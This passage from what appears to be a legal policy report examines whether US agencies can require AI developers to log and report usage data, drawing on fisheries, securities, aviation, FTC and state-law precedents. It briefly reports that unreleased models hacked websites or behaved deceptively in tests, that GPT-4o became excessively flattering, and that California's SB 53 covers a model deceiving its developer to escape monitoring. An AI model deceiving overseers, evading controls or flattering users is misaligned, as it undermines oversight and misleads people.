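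A well-supported logging rule could still be lawful under the ruling. Elrod accepted that a government has some interest in checking what companies report about themselves, and that it need not wait for a violation. An AI agency could cite cases in which a company's reports left out something serious, as Cruise's first reports did. Its case would be even stronger if the log recorded facts that no existing report contained.

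### Onboard monitors and *Loper Bright*

The same fishing law led to the most important recent ruling on how judges review agencies' powers. A separate 2020 rule required some Atlantic herring boats to carry a monitor to gather data on the catch. The government paid to train the monitors and process their data, but boat owners had to pay the monitors' wages and travel, which the agency estimated at $710 a day. Although a monitor is a person and not a device, the legal question was close to the one AI logging would raise, which is whether an agency that may require observation can also make the company pay for it.

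The Act states that a fishery plan may "require that one or more observers be carried on board", but that provision doesn't specify who pays them. Lower courts upheld the rule, relying partly on *Chevron* deference, a 1984 doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Fishing companies took two cases to the Supreme Court, which abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

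Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still conclude that Congress gave an agency discretion. If so, they must determine how far that discretion extends and whether the agency had sound reasons for how it used it. The Supreme Court did not rule on whether the herring boats had to pay, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts.

One of them, *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, returned to the federal trial court in Rhode Island, where Judge William Smith upheld the payment requirement again in July 2025, this time without deference. He observed that companies normally pay to comply with regulations, so Congress did not need to say so. He also reasoned that the Act penalises owners who fail to pay for observer services, which would make little sense if owners never had to pay. He read the "necessary and appropriate" provision as a deliberate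 grant of broad discretion.

The companies argued that Congress had provided for industry payment only in particular settings, such as foreign vessels, and so had withheld it elsewhere. The case is now before an appeals court, where two outside groups have filed briefs against the rule. Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues in *Relentless v. Dept of Commerce* (2026) that authority to put monitors on boats does not include authority to make fishermen pay them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reaches the same conclusion about the herring rule in *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, but it concedes that a general power to make rules can let an agency fill in details.

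The *Loper Bright* case was on hold in January 2026, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026), and the dispute may end without a final ruling. That spring, the head of NOAA Fisheries told the regional fishing council to "revise and potentially withdraw" the payment requirement. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), by the fishermen's lead lawyer, notes that the official's letter cited a presidential order against costly fishing regulations and did not mention the end of *Chevron* deference.

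Elrod read the catch-all words as limiting the agency to measures that were worth their cost, while Smith, interpreting the same words, emphasised how much Congress had left to the agency's judgment. Part of the difference is explained by the facts. In the herring case, the agency could also rely on a provision that named observers, and it wanted the monitors to make its catch estimates more accurate, whereas the trackers would mostly have repeated what captains had already declared. An AI agency that relied on a catch-all provision alone would be taking a considerable risk, because the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

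### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that tracks orders and trades in American shares and options from beginning to end. In May 2010 share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took months to reconstruct what had happened from scattered records. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to plan and build a single system to which brokers would also have to send their data.

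The SEC relied mainly on section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets it require exchanges and similar bodies to act jointly in "planning, developing, operating, or regulating" a national market system or its facilities. Section 17(a) of the same law also requires exchanges and brokers to "make and keep" the records the SEC prescribes. Neither provision mentions an audit trail. But "developing" a system clearly involves building something, so section 11A is a much better basis for requiring a particular design than authority to ask questions would be.

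The project took far longer and cost far more than the SEC had planned. In November 2016 the agency approved the exchanges' design and expected them to start reporting a year later. The first contractor missed that deadline, and in 2019 the exchanges replaced it with FINRA. Brokers began to report in 2020, and the system wasn't fully in place until 2024, 12 years after the rule. In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost at most about $55 million a year to run, but by 2025 its annual budget was close to $250 million.

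In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for sharing those costs. The formula split the fee for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. It also allowed exchanges to pass their third on to brokers, who could therefore end up paying the whole fee. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the formula in court.

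In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the funding order. The judges held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on their whole share, and that it had relied on a 2016 economic analysis even though costs had since risen well above the forecast. They did not decide whether the SEC had the authority to order the database. The exchanges kept it running, but the SEC had no lawful formula for charging the industry.

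AI logging could produce the same kind of dispute, because the model's developer, its host and an application developer may each hold part of the record of one conversation. If an agency ordered them to build a joint log, each would have a reason to argue that the others should pay. The agency would need a defensible way to divide the cost, and would have to revisit the division if the cost grew.

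### How explicit must an AI statute be?

The table below assumes that Congress has passed an AI safety law giving an agency one of the listed powers, and that the agency wants the developer of a hosted chatbot to log more than it does now. No court has ruled on an AI logging order of this kind, so the right-hand column is a judgment based on these precedents.

| Words in the statute | What the agency could probably require |
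|---|---|
| "file reports or answers to specific questions" | Figures that the company has or can work out, but no new log |
| "keep records" | Preservation of existing logs, and perhaps new entries about data that the servers already process |
| "make and keep" the records that the agency prescribes | New entries, such as the model version and any safety filter that intervened |
| require products to record specified events | Logging built into the product, including copies that run on a customer's machine |

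The second row is the hard case. There is a good argument that the words "keep records" are enough to let a regulator require that a model be built to record data. A car needs memory and backup power to record a crash, but every request to a hosted model already passes through a server, and the developer can record it by adding some code. There is therefore little difference between requiring the developer to keep a record and requiring it to design the product to make one. Duties to keep records also commonly require companies to create them. An employer that must keep records of working hours still has that duty if it has no time clock. Otherwise, companies could reduce their duties by recording less.

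Supporters of this reading could also cite Smith's ruling, because he did not require Congress to spell out every consequence of a power and he expected companies to pay for compliance. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' interpretations, but it left Congress free to grant broad powers in general terms.

Developers would have a substantial reply. The federal law on working hours requires employers to "make, keep, and preserve" records, and the securities law uses "make and keep". A judge reading an AI statute without deferring to the agency would ask why Congress had left out "make", and might conclude that "keep" only forbids a company to discard records it already has. A full log of conversations would also capture what users wrote, so the loss of privacy that troubled Elrod would extend to millions of people the agency doesn't regulate. Some developers sell services on the promise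 that they won't retain customers' data, and a logging order would change what those customers had bought. Courts also look for clear authority behind rules of great economic or political significance, and developers would certainly claim that a logging mandate is one.

The reply seems stronger the more data the agency wants recorded. The words "keep records" would probably support requiring a short log of facts that the developer's servers already process, such as the time, the model version and whether a filter intervened. They would be a weak basis for requiring the developer to store every conversation, and weaker still for an open-weight model, whose developer may receive no data to keep.

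Some legal scholars want Congress to remove the doubt by giving agencies express authority over the design of digital systems, so that agencies can verify whether companies comply with the law (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024, *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*). They also want agencies to have explicit power to make companies create information, because companies sometimes claim not to have it or choose not to study their own systems. For example, an agency could order a company to test two versions of a screen on its users to find out whether one misleads people.

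For the highest-stakes systems, such as voting machines and power grids, Cohen and colleagues would let agencies require "full reproducibility". A company would have to preserve the code, data and operating environment needed to run the system again and get exactly the same output. They acknowledge that this could be expensive and might rule out some engineering methods. Keeping a chatbot log would normally require much less.

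Cohen and colleagues published their proposal in January 2024, five months before *Loper Bright*, when an agency could still hope that judges would defer to its reading of a vague statute. The case for express authority is stronger now. The EU AI Act already sets explicit design requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. An American statute could authorise an agency to require that covered AI systems "automatically record the events the agency specifies". That would settle most of the argument over what the statute's wording allows, but the agency would still have to justify the cost of each item it wanted logged.

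## Can monitoring be added after an AI system has been released?

An agency with clear authority to require logging still has to decide when to require it. If it waits until an AI system shows signs of causing harm, it spares products that turn out to be safe from the requirement, and it knows better what to ask for. But waiting means retrofitting, or adding recording to copies that people already use, and working out what happened before the recording began. Retrofitting is easy for some AI systems and nearly impossible for others, and it cannot recover unrecorded events for any of them.

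### Events that nobody recorded

Suppose a company releases a health chatbot in January and updates the model in June. In September, after news stories about overdoses, an agency orders the company to log every answer about drug doses. The first month of logs contains 12 dangerous answers per million conversations. The agency can't tell whether the June update raised the rate from 4 or lowered it from 30, so it doesn't know whether to reverse the update.

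A company that kept the January model can recover part of this baseline. It can put recent questions to the old version and count the dangerous answers, much as OpenAI's researchers replay real conversations through a new model before release. This shows how the old version would respond to today's users, but not what people asked in the spring or whether anyone took the wrong dose. Anyone who downloaded the old version of an open-weight model can still test it, while outsiders can't test an old version of a hosted model if the developer has retired it.

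### What a late order can still obtain

The table assumes that an agency acts a year after release and has whatever legal power it needs. The entries are judgments about typical cases.

| Deployment | Who could supply data | From the past year | From now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Developer or cloud host | Conversations and usage counts that the company still has | Nearly all use |
| Hosted model, with a contract that forbids retention | Host and business customer | Billing totals, and whatever the customer kept | Nearly all use, if the order overrides the contract |
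| Model built into another firm's product | Maker of the product | The maker's own logs | Use after the maker changes the product |
| Model on users' devices | Maker of the device or software | Sales and download figures | Use on devices that install an update |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Cloud hosts and large business users | Download counts and hosts' usage records | Use on commercial servers, and very little on private machines |

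When a firm builds its product on someone else's model, an order to the model's developer might produce only traffic totals. To get more detail, the agency would have to demand a list of the developer's business customers and then send orders to each of them, including many small firms that have never dealt with a regulator. The records would also be spread across many systems, and Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

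The maker of a model that runs on phones or laptops can send an update that adds recording. Devices that stay offline won't receive it, and some owners will decline it. If cautious people are more likely to decline, the data will overrepresent careless users. The maker would also need to know how many devices report, to avoid the problem with uneven vehicle telemetry, where better-connected cars appear to crash more.

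Monitoring is hardest to add after release when a model's weights are open, though the difficulty depends on where the copies run. Stein and colleagues distinguish copies on rented cloud servers, where a host still receives and processes the usage data, from copies on privately owned hardware, where the "hosts" are many small actors and collecting data at scale would be difficult. The developer can publish a new version with recording added, but this doesn't change the copies people already have. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people a model reaches, since a single download might serve a million people or never be run.

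### The OpenAI chat logs

A copyright lawsuit has tested how quickly a developer of hosted models can start keeping data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether people were using the chatbot to read their articles. OpenAI normally stores consumer chats, but it erases deleted and temporary chats within 30 days.

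The publishers raised these deletions with a federal court in New York in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May the company still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On May 13 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied from that day forward, even when a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

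The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered most business customers who use OpenAI's models through its API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

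The duty lasted about four and a half months, until both sides agreed to end it as of September 26, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve chats from accounts linked to dozens of named web domains, mostly news sites.

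OpenAI (2025) told the court that compliance would take months of engineering time, but that estimate looks too high, at least for a simple freeze on deletion. The company says the data it still holds begin in April 2025, a month before the May 13 order, so it seems to have stopped erasing chats almost immediately and kept the deleted chats that were still within the 30-day window before erasure. Chats that users deleted between late January and early April were probably already gone. If OpenAI had erased chats as soon as users deleted them, the order would have preserved none of the chats deleted before it was issued.

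An agency looking for a baseline would have had more data than these dates suggest, because OpenAI was already keeping tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business. But deleted chats may differ from the rest. Stein accepted as a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People may also be more likely to delete chats about suicide or illness, so a harm rate based only on the surviving chats could be too low.

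The dispute over the logs continued after the duty ended. In January 2026 Stein upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million chat logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable, CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* reports. Whether or not the allegation is true, it matters for the design of a logging rule, because a company could keep every record in a form that an agency can't search.

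The court's order had no effect on customers with "zero data retention" agreements. OpenAI never logs what these customers send or what its models answer, so there was nothing to preserve. An agency that wanted data on this traffic would have to order OpenAI to create a record. This is technically possible, but OpenAI would have to break its promise to those customers. OpenAI told the court that legal research services, for example, rely on its retention policies when they deal with their own clients. If a logging requirement exists before customers sign these contracts, they can decide whether to buy on those terms.

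### Retrofitting cockpit voice recorders

Adding monitoring to existing aircraft can require new hardware. American aircraft have had to carry cockpit voice recorders that keep only the last two hours of sound. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco's airport where other aircraft were waiting, and descended below 100 feet before climbing away. By the time airline officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. In 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that new aircraft carry 25-hour recorders and that operators retrofit many existing aircraft with them by January 2024.

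In December 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed requiring 25-hour recorders only on new aircraft. NTSB (2024) objected that airplanes can stay in service for more than 40 years, so investigators would keep losing recordings for decades. It listed 14 investigations since 2018 that overwritten recordings had hampered, including one into the Alaska Airlines flight that suddenly lost cabin pressure in January 2024.

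Congress settled the matter in May 2024 by requiring the retrofit. Operators must fit 25-hour cockpit voice recorders by May 16, 2030, to existing aircraft that airlines fly and to other airliners designed for 30 or more passengers. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* told operators in August 2026 that this duty applies without any further rule. The deadline is more than 11 years after the NTSB's recommendation.

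The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) gives the costs of putting 25-hour recorders in new and existing aircraft. In a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000. The FAA put the total at $150.7 million for aircraft built over the next 20 years and $581.8 million for retrofitting all 23,273 existing aircraft with recorders.

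The second total is too high for the retrofit that Congress ordered, which excludes many smaller aircraft. The NTSB counted about 13,500 airplanes under its own narrower proposal, and equipping them at the same price would cost about $338 million. But the FAA's figure covers only equipment, and some older aircraft will need extra parts and labour.

Waiting raised the cost. Europe has required 25-hour recorders in large aircraft built since January 2021. If the United States had done the same, installing one in each affected aircraft built since then would have cost at most $5,209. Owners of those built with two-hour recorders now face a bill of $25,000 per aircraft.

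A longer recording also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. According to the FAA, investigators did not hear about the San Francisco incident until 46 hours after it happened. A recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power, so a 25-hour model would have saved the conversation only if the jet was powered for no more than about 25 of those hours. Harm from a chatbot may take months to be discovered, and a log that the developer erases after 30 days would often be gone by then.

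Airlines can find every aircraft they operate, and the NTSB pointed out that they could replace many flight recorders during regular maintenance, but a downloaded model never has to return to its developer. The developer therefore has no way to add logging code to it, even though the code would cost far less than a new recorder.

### When is it worth acting before release?

An agency can use a simple calculation to compare monitoring built in before release with monitoring added afterward. Using invented numbers, let p = 0.2 be the chance that the agency will ever need the data, and V = 100 the value of complete data that include a baseline. Monitoring that a developer builds in before release is then worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, before subtracting its cost.

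If the agency waits, it spends nothing unless the need arises. It then reaches only a share of use, r. The data would be worth Y at full coverage, which is less than V because the baseline is missing, and the late order costs K. So:

value of waiting = p × (r × Y − K)

highest cost worth paying now = p × V − value of waiting

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use a late order reaches (r) | 100% | 30% |
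| Value of late data at full coverage (Y) | 80 | 60 |
| Cost of the late order (K) | 5 | 5 |
| Net value of the late order | 75 | 13 |
| Value of waiting | 15 | 2.6 |
| Highest cost worth paying now | 5 | 17.4 |

For the open-weight model, waiting is worth 0.2 × (18 − 5) = 2.6, so building monitoring in now is worthwhile if it costs less than 17.4. For the hosted model the threshold is only 5, because a late order would recover most of the value. Both thresholds fall in proportion to the chance of needing the data. If that chance is 0.02 instead of 0.2, they are 1.74 and 0.5, and even cheap monitoring might not be worth requiring.

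This comparison is weak because it assumes that built-in monitoring works in every copy. Logging for an open-weight model has to be built into the software that runs it, and anyone can run the same model with different software. If logging stayed on for only 40% of use, early monitoring would be worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the threshold would fall from 17.4 to 5.4, only slightly above the one for a hosted model. The calculation therefore strongly supports collecting data on open-weight models early, but gives much weaker support for doing so through logging built into the software.

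Agencies also seldom know p or V. The FAA couldn't estimate how many accidents longer recordings would prevent, so it calculated how many deaths its rule for new aircraft would have to prevent to justify the cost. At the government's value of $13.7 million per life, preventing about five deaths over 20 years would cover the rule's discounted cost of $69.7 million. An AI agency could publish the same kind of break-even figure and let critics judge whether it is plausible.

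### Would an early rule record the wrong things?

An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to produce the behavior. A monitoring rule written a year earlier might have required companies to count insults and dangerous instructions, but those counts would not have revealed the flattery.

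This objection lowers the thresholds but doesn't remove them. If an early log has only a 50% chance of containing the right facts, and the agency can still issue a late order when it doesn't, both thresholds halve, to 8.7 for the open-weight model and 2.5 for the hosted one.

The best reply is to require companies to keep basic facts about events and to choose the metrics later. Ezell and colleagues, who write about AI agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or programming, recommend that developers and deployers retain information including activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, and give it to investigators on request. An agency could calculate a new measure from these records years later, which it couldn't do from a quarterly total of insults. Requiring companies to report only when ordered would also keep routine paperwork low, though the agency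 would still need regular exposure counts to notice that something was wrong.

A minimal log of times, model versions and filter interventions would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery either, because the evidence was in the replies. A developer could also keep the full text of a small random sample of conversations. Sampling one in a thousand from 100 million would give 100,000 conversations. If reviewers found no harm in any of them, the developer could rule out rates of harm above about 30 per million.

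### Would the logs themselves be dangerous?

People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and a store of those conversations would attract hackers, litigants and the police. Pilots had similar privacy concerns about 25-hour cockpit recorders. Thirty-seven commenters raised such concerns with the FAA, and some warned that crews would speak less openly if employers might later hear the recordings.

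The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate. An AI statute could limit the agency's use of logs in the same way, but that would leave other uses open. The FAA conceded that it doesn't control what the aircraft's owner does with a recording. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited team could open, yet its ordinary safeguards for users didn't stop the court from ordering it to hand over 20 million logs. Limiting what the company has to store is therefore safer than relying on everyone to handle the data well.

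An agency also wouldn't always need to see conversations. OpenAI offered the publishers targeted searches of a sample and broad statistics on how people had used ChatGPT, but the publishers refused. They had a reason to want the text, since they were trying to prove copying. A regulator estimating a harm rate could often accept counts, provided it could check that the company had classified a few hundred cases correctly.

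### Would it amount to a ban on open release?

A statute that required every copy of a model to report its use would in effect ban open-weight releases, because a developer couldn't comply and still let people run the model privately. People would lose the benefits of these releases, such as independent research, cheaper products and the ability to keep sensitive data on their own machines. These losses would probably be too great to justify the rule. Copies already in circulation would still work, and developers in other countries could keep releasing new open-weight models.

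The objection holds against mandatory telemetry in open-weight models, but an agency has other ways to learn about them. It could require commercial hosts to record which model and version each customer runs and how heavily. A size threshold would exempt small hosts. Stein and colleagues mention the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent, which they describe as covering platforms with more than 45 million active EU users. But a duty on hosts would not cover models run privately, and people who want to avoid monitoring, including criminals, would have a reason to run them that way.

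Surveys can reach some private users. Stein and colleagues also suggest data donation, in which people agree to share their AI conversations with researchers. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, and few will donate evidence of a crime, so these methods are better at detecting accidental harm than deliberate misuse.

Hospitals could supply the count of injuries. If a survey found that two million adults a year ask open-weight models about drug doses, and hospitals identified 60 injuries among them, the rate would be 30 per million users. Patients might not know which model or version they had used, so the rate would rarely show whether an update had increased injuries. But hospitals could start asking patients about AI advice before a model's release, which would give the agency a baseline without requiring the developer to change anything.

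## What can American regulators already demand from AI developers?

American regulators can make an AI developer hand over most of the records it already has. They have much less power to make it report regularly, and almost none to make it run a study or create a log. The FDA and NHTSA have some of those powers, but only over products that count as medical devices or vehicle equipment. For a general-purpose chatbot, regulators' power to demand existing records comes mainly from consumer protection law, and their power to require reports comes mainly from a few state laws on catastrophic incidents and crisis referrals. No agency has clear power to make the developer of such a chatbot run a study or create a log.

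### Special reports to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies to most companies, including AI companies. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the agency order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about their business and conduct. The FTC can do this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and it describes section 6(b) as authority for wide-ranging studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose".

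In September 2025 the FTC's three commissioners voted unanimously to send such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots to consumers: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders concern AI companions, which simulate a friend or confidant. The *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites media reports that some firms had released companions without adequately evaluating or monitoring their effects on children.

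The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks for a surprising amount of what an agency would need to calculate a harm rate.

| Type of data | What the FTC asked for |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Registered and unregistered users, subscribers, and daily and monthly active users, for each month |
| Intensity of use | Median, 75th and 95th percentiles of sessions per user, minutes per session, and minutes per day and month |
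| Subgroups | All of those figures by age group |
| Harms | Each output that the company had linked to a negative impact or a common complaint, with its date |
| Prevalence | Statistics on sexually themed outputs, by age group |
| Detection | How the company finds problems, such as classifiers, human reviewers or complaints |
| System | The underlying models, and the date the company deployed each version |

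With these answers, the FTC could divide harmful outputs by monthly active users, compare teenagers with adults, and check whether the rate changed after an update. Of the American demands on AI developers described here, this one comes closest to collecting both the numerator and the denominator of a harm rate.

The session figures are of limited use because the FTC asked for percentiles, not totals. Suppose a chatbot has a million users on one day, with a median of 2 sessions each, a 75th percentile of 4 and a 95th percentile of 20. Even if nobody held more than 20 sessions, the total could be anywhere from 2.8 million to 7 million. The FTC could calculate a rate per user, but a rate per session would be uncertain by a factor of 2.5. The FTC could have avoided this by also asking for the total.

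The harm figures have a worse problem, because companies had to list only the outputs they themselves had linked to a negative impact. The questions about detection methods would help the FTC notice a company that had hardly looked for harm, but would not allow it to correct the company's figures.

The orders also covered only information that a company possessed or controlled. If it couldn't answer a question fully, it had to give what it had and explain the gap. It also had 14 days to name anyone else who held the missing information. This requirement would be useful to any AI regulator, because it makes companies identify who is in the supply chain between a model's developer and its users.

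Each company had 45 days to file a single report covering the period since January 2022. The FTC often takes years to review companies' answers and publish its findings, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The agency reports confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form, so readers may not be able to compare the seven companies from the published findings.

### Could the FTC require regular reports?

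The FTC used only part of its section 6(b) power in its 2025 orders. It can also require annual reports and address an order to a whole class of companies. For decades it has collected yearly sales and marketing figures from the largest cigarette makers. In the 1970s it ordered about 450 large manufacturers to report their financial results by line of business. Many did not keep their accounts that way, but a federal appeals court upheld the orders in 1978. A yearly report on users, conversations and known harms for each model version would probably take a chatbot developer less work than the line-of-business reports took those manufacturers.

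The FTC could probably obtain regular exposure figures without a new statute, much as NHTSA could ask for mileage. But an order to ten or more companies would need White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The FTC issued only seven orders in 2025, so it didn't need that approval.

Even a yearly report would provide much less than standing telemetry. It would arrive too late to catch a faulty update that lasted a week, and the power to demand written reports doesn't clearly include the power to demand a live data feed. "Answers to specific questions" is even harder to read as authority to make a developer follow a sample of users for six months or add new fields to its logs. If the FTC asked how many users a chatbot had harmed, the developer could truthfully answer that it had never found out.

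The penalties are weak too. Congress set the penalty for an overdue report at $100 a day, and it is still under $1,000 after adjustments for inflation, compared with up to $27,874 a day for a missing crash report. The more serious threat is that a federal court will order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it refuses.

### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's other main tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or sworn testimony. A demand has to concern conduct that may have broken the law, but in practice this lets the FTC request a wide range of information. For example, if a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, its internal records of harm to teenagers are relevant to whether the advertisement was deceptive.

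The FTC sent these demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026, as part of a probe it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long. The demands sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies promised with what they knew.

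The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. Much of the evidence may therefore concern testing and be of little use for estimating how often released products hurt people.

Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, though Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, gives no names. The agency also plans to send document demands to more organisations. Testimony can fill gaps in documents. For example, logs would not record why a company stopped running a classifier, but an executive could explain it under oath.

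An investigation can lead to monitoring duties if the company settles. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled FTC charges over its use of facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. It accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and agreed to test and monitor any similar system it used afterwards. Like NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, this one binds a single company and came after people had complained of harm.

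The FTC can also write industry-wide rules against unfair or deceptive practices, including requirements meant to prevent them. In theory, such a rule could require chatbot companies to keep certain logs. The agency would first have to identify an unfair or deceptive practice and show that it is widespread, and the procedure is slower than ordinary rulemaking. Failing to measure harm may be careless without being unfair or deceptive, so a general logging rule would be hard to defend under this authority.

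State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. If the case goes forward, they can seek the company's internal records through the court.

### The Defense Production Act

From 2023 to 2025, the federal government had a recurring reporting requirement specifically for AI developers. President Joe Biden created it in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, and based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can meet national defence needs.

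Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from companies, "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as are needed to administer the Act, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. It also covers studies of whether industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department uses this power to survey suppliers of products such as semiconductors and ship parts. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

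The 2023 order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department "on an ongoing basis" about:

- their training plans and the security around them
- who held the model's weights and how the company protected them
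- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final rule.

The duty covered how companies built and tested models much more than how people used them. A developer could have fully complied without revealing how many users it had or whether any of them had been hurt. The data would have helped officials identify which companies had powerful models, but not calculate a harm rate.

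President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Section 705 did not depend on the order, so a later president could use it again while it is in force. The section expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

Opponents argued that the Act was for defence supply, not for regulating the safety of a commercial technology. They also argued that an industry survey is done once, while Biden had demanded continuing reports. The order was revoked before any court had decided these questions.

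The objection about purpose is much stronger than the one about frequency. Section 705 plainly covers "reports" and the keeping of records, and neither term limits a company to filing once. But the reports must serve the Act's purposes, and it would be hard to explain how counting a health chatbot's dosing errors helps the government supply the armed forces. Data on stolen model weights or AI-assisted attacks on military suppliers would fit the law much better. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether a reporting requirement serves those purposes.

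### State laws on catastrophic incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

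- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

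A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

These definitions leave out most of the harm that chatbots are likely to do. If a chatbot told 3,000 people to take the wrong dose of a drug and some of them died, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights and the model did not escape control. For each incident that does qualify, SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state how many people use the model.

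Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could write that the risk is low without saying how many of its own AI agents are running or what they are doing. Charnock and colleagues' proposal to disclose internal usage would provide that information.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. If a company's framework promises to monitor its models in a particular way after release, that promise becomes enforceable, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, and has general powers to subpoena records. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services inspect logs or order a study.

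New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a stricter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators have taken up their own frontier-AI bill, SB 315.

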